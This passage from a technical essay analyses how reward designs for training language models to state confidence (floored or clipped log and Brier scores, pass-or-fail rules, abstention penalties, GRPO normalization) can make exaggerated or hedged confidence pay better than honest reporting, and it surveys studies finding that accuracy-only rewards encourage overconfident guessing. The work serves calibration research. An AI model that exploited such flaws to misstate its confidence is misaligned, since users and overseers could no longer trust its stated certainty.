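| 0.98 | −0.409 | −0.318 | −0.346 |
| 1.00 | −∞ | −0.300 | −0.346 |

The floor changes nothing for reports up to 0.95. Above that, the loss when the event does not happen stays at 3.00, while the score when it does happen keeps improving. In the odds formula, the outcome weight for the event not happening is then zero, so the expected score keeps rising up to a report of 1.

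In this example, the honest report is still a local maximum of the expected score, so a learner that could only adjust its report in tiny steps might stay there. But a language model samples different reports. If some of its responses say 100%, they score higher on average than the honest ones, and training makes those responses more likely.

For a floor at −c and a belief above one half, only two reports can be best. One is the honest report, which is the peak of the part of the curve that the floor doesn't touch. The other is 1, the top of the part where the floor applies. (A report of 0 has an expected score of −pc, which is worse than the −(1 − p)c of a report of 1.) The expected loss of an honest report is

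H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

and the expected loss of a report of 1 is (1 − p)c. The learner therefore switches from honesty to certainty at the belief where

H(p) = (1 − p)c

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives H(p)/(1 − p) = c. The left side rises steadily from ln 4 (about 1.386) at a belief of one half towards infinity as the belief approaches 1, so each floor below −ln 4 has exactly one switch point above one half. By symmetry, each such floor also has one below one half, where the best report becomes 0. For the floor at ln 0.05, the upper switch point is about 0.873, although on that side the floor only affects reports above 0.95.

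| Floor on the log score | Floor affects reports above | Best report is 1 for beliefs above |
|---|---|---|
| ln 0.001 = −6.91 | 0.999 | 0.9973 |
| ln 0.01 = −4.61 | 0.99 | 0.973 |
| ln 0.05 = −3.00 | 0.95 | 0.873 |
| ln 0.10 = −2.30 | 0.90 | 0.761 |
| ln 0.20 = −1.61 | 0.80 | 0.577 |
| ln 0.25 = −1.39 | 0.75 | 0.500 |

When the floor is low and the chance of being wrong is a small number d, H is approximately d(1 − ln d). A learner then expects a better score from reporting certainty than from reporting honestly if d is below about e (2.72) times the floor probability. With a floor at 0.001, this happens when her chance of being wrong is below about 0.0027.

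If the floor is ln(1/4), about −1.386, or higher, honest reporting maximizes the expected score only for beliefs of exactly 0 or 1, except that it ties for best at a belief of one half when the floor is exactly ln(1/4). The range from the Atari work, −1 to 1, is still a natural default, and it puts the floor of a log score at −1, well above this threshold. A learner with a belief of 0.6 then has an expected score of −0.67 for reporting 0.6 and −0.40 for reporting 1.

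Ye and colleagues show by counterexample that the score is not proper with their own floor at 0.001. Suppose an event has a probability d of not happening, where d is below 0.001. If the event doesn't happen, the honest report already receives the floored score, so raising the report to 1 doesn't change the score. If the event happens, raising the report to 1 gains −ln(1 − d). The expected gain is therefore −(1 − d) ln(1 − d), which is positive. This counterexample covers beliefs above 0.999, but by the switch-point equation the problem extends down to 0.9973, where the honest report is still above the floor. At a belief of 0.998, the honest report has an expected score of −0.0144, while a report of 1 has an expected score of −0.0138.

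The affected region is nearly three times as wide as the counterexample shows, but the incentive is tiny. A learner gains most from reporting certainty instead of its true belief when the probability it assigns to the unlikely outcome equals the floor. With a floor of 0.001, that gain is about 0.001 on a score that runs from −6.9 to 0. With a floor of 0.05, it is 0.049. A floor of 0.001 is unlikely to do much harm in a yes-or-no task, but it can matter more in a question with dozens of unlikely options, because the learner gains by reporting zero for each sufficiently unlikely one.

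The switch point is simpler for the Brier score. With a floor at −c, the learner does better by reporting 1 than by reporting her belief p whenever p is above c, because an honest report loses p(1 − p) on average and a report of 1 loses (1 − p)c. A floor at −0.81 changes the score only for reports above 0.9 that turn out wrong, yet it makes 1 the best report for every belief above 0.81.

Clipping to between −1 and 1 does not change the Brier score as defined here, because that score already lies between −1 and 0. Some programs instead add up the squared errors for both outcomes, as Ye and colleagues do across all the options of a question, and their score ranges from −2 to 0. For two outcomes it is twice the ordinary score, so clipping it at −1 is the same as flooring the ordinary score at −0.5. A learner that gives an outcome a probability above one half then gets the best expected score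 by reporting 1.

### A ceiling on the score

A ceiling lowers high scores to a fixed maximum. Suppose an engineer caps the log score at ln 0.95. A report above 0.95 gets the same score as a report of 0.95 if the event happens and a lower score if it doesn't, so a learner that assigns the event a probability of 0.99 does best by reporting 0.95.

For beliefs between 0.05 and 0.95, the honest report remains optimal under the ceiling, because the ceiling doesn't change that report's score and can only lower the scores of other reports, which were already worse on average. A floor can make a dishonest report optimal because it raises the scores of reports that used to be bad. As the previous section explained, a floor is a convex transform and rewards overconfidence, while a ceiling is concave and rewards hedging. In this example, the ceiling moves no report by more than 0.05, but a floor at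 the matching point moves the optimal report for a belief of 0.88 to 1.

### Clipping the report

To clip the report, the engineer replaces any stated probability above 0.95 with 0.95, and any below 0.05 with 0.05, before computing the score. If the learner's belief is 0.9, reporting 0.9 still has an expected score of −0.325. Every report from 0.95 to 1 has an expected score of −0.346, so the learner no longer gains by exaggerating.

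For two outcomes, clipping the reported probability to between 0.05 and 0.95 is the same as giving the log score a floor at ln 0.05 and a ceiling at ln 0.95. A report above 0.95 scores ln 0.95 if the event happens and ln 0.05 if it doesn't. A floor alone can reward exaggeration because it limits the loss from an extreme report without limiting the gain.

The slope condition requires a single weight w to govern the slopes for both outcomes. Clipping the report sets w to zero beyond the clip, so both slopes become zero and the score stays proper. Flooring the score makes only the second slope zero, so no single w fits both slopes and the score is no longer proper.

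The clipped score is only weakly proper. A learner with a belief of 0.97 gets the same expected reward for any report between 0.95 and 1, so any such report means only "at least 0.95". Clipping at 0.001 and 0.999 loses too little information to matter for most purposes.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive a clipped report differently in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, starting with a user who wants to see an answer only if the model's stated confidence is at least some threshold t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and withholding the answer earns 2t − 1. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so showing it earns more than withholding it exactly when p is above t. Reporting p honestly therefore leads to the best decision at every threshold.

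Averaging this reward over thresholds produces a proper score, and the distribution of thresholds determines which one. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the result is a Brier score plus a point for a correct answer. If each threshold t is weighted in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which makes thresholds near 0 and 1 more common, the result is a log score. Those weights have no finite total between 0 and 1, so Wu and colleagues restrict the thresholds to between a small number ε and 1 − ε. Their reward then contains the report clipped to the same range. Two confidences above 1 − ε lead every user in the model to the same decision, so they earn the same reward.

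The conflict between a finite penalty and honest reporting predates language models. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) studied strictly proper scoring systems for students who answer test questions with probabilities. The truncated logarithmic system associated with this work gives the log score a finite minimum. A system that truncates only the score is a floor, with the switch points worked out above.

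*In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) credits the same researchers with a theorem that explains why clipping is harder with more than two options. They proved that the log score is the only proper score given by a differentiable function of the probability assigned to what happened. McCutcheon showed that the function need not be differentiable, so the result also covers a floored log score, which has a kink. With two options, the Brier score is also such a function, so the theorem holds only for three or more.

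Suppose a learner gives three options probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and its log score has a floor at ln 0.05. Its expected score is −0.759 if it reports honestly and −0.739 if it reports 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding a ceiling at ln 0.95 doesn't help, because neither report comes near it. Removing the incentive requires changing the whole report before scoring it, by raising the smallest probability to 0.05 and shrinking the others in proportion until the total is 1. Both reports then become 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, with an expected score of −0.789, so the learner gains nothing by dropping the unlikely option. A common shortcut is to raise small probabilities to 0.05 and then divide everything by the new total. This leaves a slight incentive to exaggerate, which in this example raises the expected score by 0.0006.

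### What *Rewarding Doubt* clips, and what it found

*Rewarding Doubt* trained models to state confidence in their own answers as a whole number from 0 to 10. According to its main text, the reward is a log score with the confidence clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999. The clipping applies to the reported confidence, and *Rewarding Doubt* acknowledges that it makes confidences beyond the limits indistinguishable.

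The appendix gives a slightly different formula. For a wrong answer, it takes the logarithm of 1 − q or 0.999, whichever is smaller. This clips reports near 0 but not reports near 1, so a wrong answer with a confidence of 10 would still score minus infinity. The researchers also scaled the reward to run from −1 to 1, which requires a finite minimum, so they probably used the two-sided clip described in the text. They applied the scaling after the clip, and because it is affine, it doesn't change which report earns the highest expected reward.

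On an 11-point scale, clipping the report at 0.001 and flooring the score at ln 0.001 have almost the same effect. Under either one, saying 10 has a higher expected score than saying 9 once the probability of being right exceeds about 0.978. The coarse scale has a larger effect than either, since a model that is 97% sure should say 9.

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The model wrote its answer first, and training then adjusted only the stated confidence, so the model could not improve its score by deliberately answering badly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Before training, the model mostly gave confidences of 8 or more, and afterward it used a wider range.

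The trained model's stated confidence also became much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure of this, AUROC, rose from 0.586 to 0.859. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. A separate classifier trained on the model's internal activations had a slightly lower ECE (0.019) but also a lower AUROC (0.817).

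Results for other models and datasets were more mixed. After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.026 on TriviaQA, while Qwen-2.5-3B's fell from 0.533 to only 0.148. Training the Llama-3 model on TriviaQA lowered its ECE on medical exam questions from 0.448 to 0.115, but its ECE on common-sense questions rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293.

Turtel and colleagues also clipped reports at 0.001 and 0.999. The model they trained with the log score had the lowest expected calibration error on 965 held-out questions, at 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the model trained with the Brier score and 0.110 for the untrained model. They trained only one model per score for this comparison, so the small gap between the log and Brier models could be due to chance. Both teams' results show that a model can become well calibrated when its reports are clipped. Neither team trained a matching model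 with a floored score, so their results don't show how much worse a floor would have been.

### Squashing functions as soft floors

Some engineers prefer a smooth curve to a hard clip. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(s), and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), flatten out for large positive and negative scores. The signed logarithm, sign(s) · ln(1 + |s|), keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The Brier and log scores are never positive, and all three functions are convex for scores at or below zero. They therefore shrink large losses more than small ones, as a floor does, and so reward overconfidence.

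The odds formula gives the size of the effect. For the sigmoid of a log score, the outcome weights are q/(1 + q)² and (1 − q)/(2 − q)². Substituting them and cancelling gives

(1 + q)/(2 − q) = √(p/(1 − p))

For a belief of 0.7, the right side is 1.528 and the best report is 0.81. For a belief of 0.8, the right side is 2 and the best report is 1, as it is for all higher beliefs.

The hyperbolic tangent distorts the log score more. It maps ln q to (q² − 1)/(q² + 1), which never falls below −1. At a belief of 0.7, the expected reward is −0.49 for an honest report and −0.30 for a report of 1. No solution of the odds formula above one half is a maximum, and the best report is 1 for every belief above one half, as with a hard floor at −1. The signed logarithm has no lower limit, so a wrong report of 1 still receives an infinite penalty, but reports shift far from the belief before that penalty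 limits them.

| Squashing function | Best report for a belief of 0.7, Brier score | Best report for a belief of 0.7, log score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sigmoid | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Signed logarithm | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Squashing distorts the Brier score less because its values span only one unit. Scaling a log score down before squashing it also reduces the distortion, once the engineer has clipped the reported probability to make the score's range finite.

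Where zero falls on the score's scale also matters, because the three functions are concave on positive scores and so reward hedging there. If an engineer adds 1 to the Brier score, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and then applies the hyperbolic tangent, the best report for a belief of 0.7 is a hedged 0.63. If the engineer applies the hyperbolic tangent without adding 1, the best report is an exaggerated 0.76. Adding 1 would not change the best report if the score were left untransformed.

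## What happens when the score becomes pass or fail?

Engineers often replace a score with a reward of 1 if the learner's output meets some standard and 0 if it doesn't. The odds formula from earlier compares the slopes of the reward under the two outcomes. Both slopes are now zero except at the single jump between 0 and 1, so the best report depends on where that jump is and what the standard measures.

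The most common pass-or-fail standard in language model training is whether the answer is right. A binary correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model with a 0.7 chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.7 whether it states a confidence of 0.1, 0.7 or 1. The reward is only weakly proper, because an honest report scores as well as any other but no better. It therefore gives a model that starts out overconfident no incentive to change.

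A cut-off at 0.5 does grade the report. The learner passes if it gave a probability above one half to what happened, which is the weakly proper zero-one score from earlier. Moving the cut-off makes the score improper. Suppose a report above 0.8 counts as predicting the event and any lower report as predicting against it. A learner with a belief of 0.7 then passes 70% of the time if it reports 0.9 but only 30% of the time if it reports 0.7, so it should exaggerate.

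A tolerance rule modifies the Brier score by rewarding a report only if its squared error is below a limit. Under this rule, an honest report can receive no reward at all.

### A fixed limit on the error

Suppose the learner earns 1 if (y − q)² is at most L. If the event happens, the error is 1 − q, so the report passes if q is at least 1 − √L. If the event doesn't happen, the report passes if q is at most √L.

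With a limit of L = 0.1, √L is about 0.316. Reports of 0.684 or more pass if the event happens, reports of 0.316 or less pass if it doesn't, and reports in between never pass. A learner who believes the probability is 0.55 and reports it earns nothing. Its best option is any report from 0.684 to 1, which passes 55% of the time. Honest reporting is optimal only for beliefs outside that middle range, and even there it ties with every other report on the same side.

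With a limit of 0.3, √L is about 0.548 and the two passing ranges overlap, so any report between about 0.452 and 0.548 passes whatever the outcome. A learner with a belief of 0.99 passes 99% of the time if it reports honestly and every time if it reports 0.5. The learner does best by hedging unless it is certain. The best strategy changes from exaggerating to hedging at a limit of 0.25, where the tolerance rule is the same as the cut-off at 0.5 except for a report of exactly 0.5.

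Starting from a different proper score doesn't help. The tolerance rule rewards the learner if it gave the actual outcome a probability of at least 1 − √L, and a pass mark on the log score also sets a minimum for that probability. For example, requiring a log score of at least −0.38 is the same as limiting the squared error to 0.1.

When a question has several options and passing requires only a minimum probability on the correct one, as with a pass mark on the log score, the learner can hedge by raising more options to that minimum. Suppose there are five options, the minimum is 0.3, and the learner's beliefs are 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. An honest report passes only if the first option is correct, which the learner believes has a 60% chance. Reporting 0.3 for each of the first three options raises its expected chance of passing to 85%.

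### Drawing the limit at random

Now suppose a computer draws the limit uniformly from 0 to 1 after the learner has reported. A squared error of 0.09 passes if the limit is above 0.09, which happens 91% of the time. In general, the chance of passing is one minus the squared error. Averaged over the two outcomes, it is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

which has a single peak at q = p. Every individual payment is still 0 or 1, yet the rule is strictly proper.

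| Report q (belief 0.55) | Chance of passing, limit 0.1 | Chance of passing, limit 0.3 | Chance of passing, random limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 45% | 45% | 69.00% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 100% | 75.00% |
| 0.55 | 0% | 55% | 75.25% |
| 0.70 | 55% | 55% | 73.00% |
| 1.00 | 55% | 55% | 55.00% |

The range of the draw affects which report is best. If the computer draws the limit uniformly from 0 to 0.5, every squared error above 0.5 is certain to fail, so all such errors are equally bad. This is the same as a floor on the Brier score at −0.5, and the best report for any belief above one half is again 1. The learner must also not see the limit before reporting, because a learner that knows the limit faces a fixed tolerance rule.

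Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed this method of paying people to remove the effect of risk aversion. The forecaster wins a fixed prize if her error, by whatever measure the researcher chooses, is smaller than an independent random number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes another solution. A researcher who knows the forecaster's utility function u pays her u⁻¹(S) instead of S, so that the two functions cancel. With only two prizes, the researcher doesn't need to know u. The forecaster's expected utility is a constant plus a positive multiple of her chance of winning the larger prize, so she maximizes that chance.

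If a training reward is always 0 or 1, any increasing function maps it to two numbers that a positive affine transform could also have produced. Squashing a binarized score with such a function therefore can't change the best report, although squashing an ordinary Brier score can.

The random limit makes the reward noisier. In the table, reporting 0.70 instead of the honest 0.55 lowers the chance of passing by only 2.25 percentage points, while a single pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of about 0.43. For the honest report, one minus the ordinary Brier score (the squared error) has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.05. An engineer who can give fractional rewards should use it directly. The random limit is useful when a later step in the pipeline accepts only pass or fail.

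### Do people respond to the binarized rule as the theory predicts?

In Hossain and Okui's experiments, participants' predictions came closer to the true probabilities under the rule. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), truth-telling under binarized rules requires only that the value of the prize not depend on which outcome occurs. The paper also notes a debate about whether people treat a lottery within a lottery like a single lottery with the same overall odds.

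Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that the rule works badly in practice. Telling participants more about the incentives made their reports less truthful. When the researchers removed the forecasting task and asked participants only to choose among the sets of incentives, most did not choose the one that is best in theory. The errors tended towards the center, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question.

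Their working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), used events whose probabilities the participants knew, so false reports could not be honest mistakes about the odds. When participants had full information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed that reports leaned towards the center, but it reanalyzed the original data and did not run a new experiment. A newer comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, which 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes, found that binarized scoring and another theoretically sound method did not always give better data online than asking people without paying them for accuracy.

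This evidence is a good reason to doubt that a proper rule makes people report honestly when they read a description of it. It is weaker evidence about models in training, because the participants had to work out what to report from an explanation, while a training algorithm adjusts the model using the actual rewards for many thousands of reports. A model that only reads about the rule in its prompt is closer to the participants' situation.

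### What happens to confidence when only right answers count?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that grading by accuracy encourages language models to state plausible falsehoods. Their earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), makes the same argument and compares models to students who guess on hard exam questions. Guessing is never worse than admitting uncertainty, because only a guess can earn a point. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a widely used chatbot that named three different dates, all wrong, when asked for Kalai's birthday. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on a test that counts only right answers it still scores better on average than "I don't know".

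Kalai and colleagues' argument is about whether a model answers, not what confidence it states. The best evidence on stated confidence comes from Damani and colleagues, who compared models trained on a correctness reward alone with models trained on that reward plus a Brier score.

In one pair of runs, they trained their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. In another pair, they used 15,000 math problems from the Big-Math collection, all with numerical answers. They repeated the HotpotQA comparison with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

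| Model and training questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | With Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Correctness only | 61.7% | 0.38 | 50.8% | 0.48 |
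| | With Brier score | 61.3% | 0.09 | 49.3% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Correctness only | 62.7% | 0.36 | 65.5% | 0.29 |
| | With Brier score | 61.8% | 0.23 | 65.6% | 0.17 |

Adding the Brier score lowered the calibration error in every comparison, and accuracy on the kind of question used in training fell by less than one percentage point. Calibration improved much less for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA than for the other models.

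In the rows for correctness-only training, accuracy and ECE on the training task add up to almost exactly 1. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so these models' average confidence must have been close to 100%. Damani and colleagues' histograms also show that the correctness-trained Qwen2.5-7B gave nearly all its HotpotQA answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the Brier score, AUROC was 0.69.

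Some of this overconfidence was there before training with the correctness reward. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B was right on 39.7% of HotpotQA questions with an ECE of 0.53, which by the same arithmetic means an average confidence of about 93%. Correctness-only training lowered its ECE to 0.37, but only because the model got better at answering. On the six other datasets, where its accuracy hardly changed, its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

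The comparison also has an important limitation because it doesn't test a model that states its confidence throughout training without being rewarded for it. The correctness-trained models never stated their confidence during training, so the researchers appended a sentence to each finished answer asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. The Brier-trained models had practiced stating confidence and had learned to write an analysis of their uncertainty first.

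Further tests suggest that the format explains only a small part of the gap. Giving the correctness-trained Qwen2.5-7B the same prompt for analyzing uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the Brier-trained model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. A separate classifier, trained to predict from the correctness-trained model's responses whether each answer was right, reached an ECE of 0.07. The responses therefore contained usable evidence about which answers were right, even though the model's stated confidence did not reflect it.

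The correctness-trained model can look calibrated when its accuracy happens to match its usual confidence of 85% to 100%. This happened on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test on which every method was right about 90% of the time. The Brier-trained model's confidences were sometimes inconsistent on unfamiliar questions. It gave several incompatible answers in different samples, and their average confidences added up to more than 1, though the excess was smaller than the correctness-trained model's.

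### Penalizing wrong answers when the model may abstain

An engineer can discourage guessing without asking for a probability at all. In the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, as Tan and colleagues describe it, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with a probability p of being right expects the following from answering:

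p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive if the model's confidence p is above t and negative if it is below, so the model should answer only when p exceeds t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. Ordinary accuracy grading has no penalty, which corresponds to t = 0, so the model should answer however unsure it is.

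Each decision shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. With t = 0.75, a model answers whether it is 76% or 99% sure. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of this type, which gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering is best whenever p exceeds 0.5. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with it on HotpotQA, then told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on the other datasets, which was better than with correctness-only training but much worse than with an added Brier score. They suggest that a model trained with the abstention reward never learns finer distinctions than the threshold, and that a model which learns to abstain on hard questions may stop trying to solve them.

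More thresholds reveal more. If a model answers a question at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 but abstains at 0.9, its confidence is between 0.7 and 0.9. A stated confidence c can stand for the whole series of decisions: answer at every threshold below c and abstain at every threshold above it. The engineer then pays the average reward over all thresholds, with a weight w(t) on each. Abstaining earns nothing, so only thresholds below c contribute:

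- Reward if right: the integral of w(t) from 0 to c
- Reward if wrong: minus the integral of w(t) × t/(1 − t) from 0 to c

Raising c slightly adds one more threshold at which the model answers. The expected gain is w(c)(p − c)/(1 − c), which is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p. The average is therefore a proper score for any nonnegative weights that keep the integrals finite, and it is strictly proper if every weight is positive. Tan and colleagues prove this in general.

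The weights determine the score. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², which is the Brier score plus a point for a correct answer. With equal weights, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c), so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1. Wu and colleagues' scheme from the previous section gives the Brier version with equal weights, because its rewards at each threshold equal those in Kalai and colleagues' scheme multiplied by 2(1 − t), plus a constant that is the same for every response.

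The random limit on the squared error works the same way. Any single limit is a poor rule, but the average over all limits from 0 to 1 is strictly proper.

### Subtracting the probability of a sampled answer

Some models express belief through the probabilities they assign to several options, rather than by writing a number. During training, the algorithm samples one option from these probabilities and rewards it. The obvious reward is 1 if the sampled option is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the binary correctness reward again, but the report now affects the expected reward because it sets the probability of sampling each option.

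Let q_a be the probability the model gives to option a, and let y_a be 1 if that option is right and 0 if not. The expected reward is the sum of q_a y_a, which is the probability the model gave to the right option. This is the linear score, and a model does best under it by putting all the probability on the most likely option. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, therefore expect a model trained this way to be overconfident.

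The repair is the reward from the earlier *SanSi* example: y_a − q_a, or correctness minus the probability the model gave to the sampled option. Antunes and colleagues credit it to eve-rlcd, an open-source decision model by Anthony Maio. The proof that its update leads to honest probabilities takes three lines. Write ∇ for the direction in which a quantity increases fastest as the model's parameters change. REINFORCE multiplies each reward by ∇ ln q_a, and the algorithm samples option a with probability q_a, so the average update is

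sum over options of q_a (y_a − q_a) ∇ ln q_a

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ ln q_a = ∇q_a / q_a, so the sampling probability cancels:

sum over options of (y_a − q_a) ∇q_a

The gradient of (y_a − q_a)² is −2(y_a − q_a) ∇q_a, so the average update equals

−½ ∇ [sum over options of (y_a − q_a)²]

This is half the gradient of the Brier score for several options. The method works because of the cancellation in the middle step: the algorithm rarely samples an unlikely option, but makes a proportionally larger update when it does.

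Subtracting q_a changes the direction of the average update because q_a depends on which option the algorithm sampled. Subtracting a baseline that is the same for every option would leave the average update unchanged, so the model would still follow the linear score.

The derivation treats y_a − q_a as a fixed number. If the engineer's code also differentiates through the q_a in the reward, the update instead climbs the average reward as written, which is the sum of q_a(y_a − q_a). With K options and a belief of p_a in option a, that average peaks at

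q_a = p_a/2 + 1/(2K)

which is halfway between the belief and an even split. With two options, this gives the earlier example's report of 0.6 for a belief of 0.7; with four, the report falls to 0.475. One line of code that tells the software to hold the reward constant decides whether the model learns to report honestly or to hedge.

The reward also works only if the probability it subtracts is the one with which the model sampled its answer. Suppose a model instead writes an answer, adds "I am 70% sure", and earns correctness minus 0.7. If the answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, its expected reward is p − q, so it does best by stating a confidence of 0 whatever p is.

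Antunes and colleagues consider this reward suitable when the engineer learns only whether the sampled option was right. In their example, a legal office sends a court letter to one department and finds out whether that department was the right one, but if it was wrong, the office doesn't find out which one was right. When the right option is known for every training example, the engineer can apply the Brier score to all the probabilities at once, which has the same optimum without the sampling noise. Antunes and colleagues did this, with a log score added.

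## What happens when scores are divided by their spread?

GRPO processes a group's scores in two steps before it updates the model. It subtracts the group's mean from each score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from that mean:

advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The small positive constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates similar in size whether a question's scores are widely spread or nearly equal. Subtracting the mean keeps honest reporting optimal, but this division can push reports to 0 or 1.

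### Subtracting the group mean

Subtracting the mean score of a group of G responses multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G but doesn't change its direction. The direction stays the same because, once the outcome is fixed, the other responses' scores don't depend on what this response reported, so subtracting them shifts the score of every possible report by the same amount on average.

This factor is 0.75 for a group of four and 0.94 for a group of 16. It is the same for every report and every outcome, so it acts like a slightly lower learning rate. Ye and colleagues prove that the factor is exact for any number of outcomes and any group larger than one. A related algorithm, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), avoids the shrinkage by subtracting the mean of only the other responses' scores.

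### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

When a group of responses forecasts the same event, all their scores depend on the same outcome. The group's standard deviation therefore has one value if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so dividing the scores by it weights the two outcomes differently.

The group of three reports from the first section shows the effect. The belief is 0.7 and the reports are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.100 if the event happens and 0.229 if it doesn't. Dividing the centered scores by these numbers gives:

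| Report | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.34 | +1.16 | −0.59 |
| 0.7 | +0.27 | +0.12 | +0.22 |
| 0.9 | +1.07 | −1.28 | +0.36 |

Before the division, the honest report was the only one that training made more likely on average. Now training favors 0.9 most.

The scores vary less when the event happens because most of these reports are nearer to 1 than to 0, and the Brier score is flatter when the report is close to the outcome. Dividing by this smaller spread gives the rewards for that outcome 2.3 times as much weight. The odds formula then multiplies the belief's odds of 2.33 by 2.3, so the best report becomes 0.84.

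### The drift of tightly clustered reports

The calculation is simplest when the reports in a group are close together. Let m be their mean, s their standard deviation, and d one report's difference from m. Over this short range, any smooth score is almost linear in the report.

If the event happens, the report's score differs from the group mean by about S'(m, 1) × d, and the standard deviation of the scores is about S'(m, 1) × s. The slope cancels, leaving an advantage of d/s. If the event doesn't happen, the slope S'(m, 0) is negative, and the same division leaves −d/s. Weighting the two by the belief gives

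p × d/s − (1 − p) × d/s = (2p − 1) × d/s

For any belief above one half, training therefore makes the higher reports in the group more likely, whatever values the group's reports are near. If the belief is 0.7 and the reports are around 0.95, the unprocessed Brier score lowers the reports, but the divided score still raises them. For a belief below one half, the reports move towards 0.

The result contains neither the score's slope nor its weight function, so the Brier score, the log score and every other smooth, strictly proper rule for two outcomes give the same drift. The factor 2p − 1 is also the slope of the expected linear score. A proper score discourages exaggeration because, as a report becomes more confident, the penalty for being wrong grows faster than the reward for being right. Dividing by the group's spread removes that difference in growth and leaves the learner with the incentives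 of the linear score.

The odds formula shows where each group is heading. For a tight cluster, the ratio of the two outcome weights is m/(1 − m), so

odds of the target = odds of the belief × odds of the group's mean

The target is the report that would be best if the weights stayed as they are. If the belief is 0.7 and the group's reports are around 0.7, the target's odds are 2.33², or 5.44, which corresponds to a report of 0.845. Once the group has moved there, the target becomes 0.927, and after the next move it becomes 0.967. If the group starts around 0.3, the target is 0.5, then 0.7, which is the honest report, and the group then continues past it.

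A belief of 0.51 leads to the same result more slowly, because each round multiplies the odds by only 1.04. At exactly 0.5, the target matches the group's current position, so training neither corrects a wrong report nor makes it worse.

### When the drift is weaker

The weights depend on the spread of the scores, so if a group's scores are equally spread under both outcomes, the distortion disappears in the limit of many responses. Any distribution of reports symmetric around one half meets this condition. Bereket and Leskovec simulated groups of 1,000 responses with a true probability of 0.7 and found that GRPO's advantages were nearly correct when the reports were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The advantages of overconfident reports were too high when the reports clustered around 0.7, and the error was larger when the reports were close to 1.

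The problem is hard to notice early in a run because a model that starts with widely spread reports can at first learn to report honestly. As its reports gather on one side of 0.5, the weights become unequal and push the reports past what the model believes.

Small groups don't have this safe beginning. With two responses, the division removes everything except which score is higher: one response gets +1 and the other −1. If the other report is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a report of q is the higher of the two with probability q. Its average advantage is 2q − 1 if the event happens and 1 − 2q if it doesn't, which makes

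(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

in total. For a belief of 0.7 this is highest at a report of 1, although the reports are as widely spread as they can be.

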